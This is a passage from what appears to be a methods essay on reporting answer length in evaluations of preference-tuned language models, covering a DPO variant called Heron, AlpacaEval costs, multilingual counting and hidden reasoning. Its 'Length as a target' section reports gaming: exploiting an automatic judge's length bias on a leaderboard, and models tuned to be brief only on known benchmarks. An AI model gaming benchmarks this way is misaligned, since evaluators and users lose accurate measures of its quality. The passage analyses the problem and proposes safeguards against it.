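Heron's mean is 380 characters below ordinary DPO's, but its median is only 260 below. Ordinary DPO left 24 answers unfinished at the limit, and Heron left 8. If each has about 8,200 characters, removing them reduces the gap between the means to about 250. So roughly a third of the reduction in mean length comes from having fewer unfinished answers, and the rest from shorter answers in general.

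The evidence that Heron writes better answers is weaker. Heron is 1.5 points behind ordinary DPO on raw win rate and 2.5 points ahead on controlled win rate. A raw win rate near 25% on 800 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.5 points, so the raw difference could easily be chance. The controlled difference might be too, and the team should calculate a confidence interval for it before claiming that Heron's answers are better. Readers could also calculate the interval, since the responses and verdicts are public.

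### Cost and table space

Counting characters takes almost no compute, but the SFT model and the rival models have to answer the same prompts. For AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, at about 510 tokens per answer, each model has to generate roughly 410,000 tokens, which takes very little compute compared with training. The answers take up less than two megabytes per model as plain English text, so storage is no reason to keep them private. Judging them takes more resources, which is one reason win rates are not in the minimum set.

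Page limits are a more serious problem, since two columns for length can become six. But only the mean, the median and the SFT model's length need to be in the main table. Bean and colleagues recommend putting their own checklist in an appendix, with an explanation for every skipped item. NeurIPS already requires a checklist with every paper and doesn't count it towards the page limit, according to the instructions reproduced in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026).

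Researchers may also be tired of new checklists. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes one for evaluations of AI models, but says that ideally the existing reporting guidelines would absorb it. That would be the best outcome for length reporting too. Most of the minimum set could become fields in the format that Batzner and colleagues designed, and evaluation software could then fill in the unit, the limit and the averages.

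### Languages

Character counts can't be compared fairly across languages, because Chinese needs far fewer characters than English for the same content. Counting bytes narrows that gap but makes Russian and Hindi text look longer relative to English, because in UTF-8 an English letter takes one byte, a Russian letter takes two, and a Hindi letter takes three.

No unit solves this, so papers should report each language separately and compare the model with its starting point in that language. If answers grew from 300 characters to 360 in Chinese and from 900 to 1,080 in English, both grew by 20%, although the English answers gained three times as many characters. Percentages aren't perfectly comparable between languages either, but they are much better than a single average over all languages.

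### Hidden reasoning

Researchers often can't see a proprietary model's reasoning, so they can't count its characters. They can still count those in the visible answer, which is what users read. If the provider discloses the number of reasoning tokens, a paper should report it in a separate column, because adding it to the answer's length would mix the model's reasoning with the text users read. The paper should also report the reasoning effort setting.

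If the provider doesn't disclose the number, the paper should report it as "not available", not as zero or a blank. Without that number, the paper can claim that one model's answers are shorter than another's, but not that the model generates less text or costs less to run.

### Length as a target

Developers can start to optimize a number once it becomes standard, as happened with AlpacaEval. Its creators originally didn't control for length because, in the data they had analyzed, people had biases similar to the automatic judge's. Dubois and colleagues write that once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, AI systems could exploit the judge's biases in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

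If conferences rewarded low average lengths, developers could train models to leave out things users need, or to be brief only on well-known benchmarks.

This is a good reason not to combine the eleven items into a single score or rank models by length. Reporting length alongside win rates makes the damage from overly short answers harder to hide, although a judge that favors short answers might not detect it. As another safeguard, Borisov and colleagues plan a set of prompts for which detail is useful, such as requests for step-by-step instructions. A model that has learned when to be brief should still write long answers to these.

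Publishing the responses also helps, because other people can then check what the model left out. But the responses cover only the prompts that were tested, so outside evaluators should sometimes measure length on prompts the developers haven't seen.
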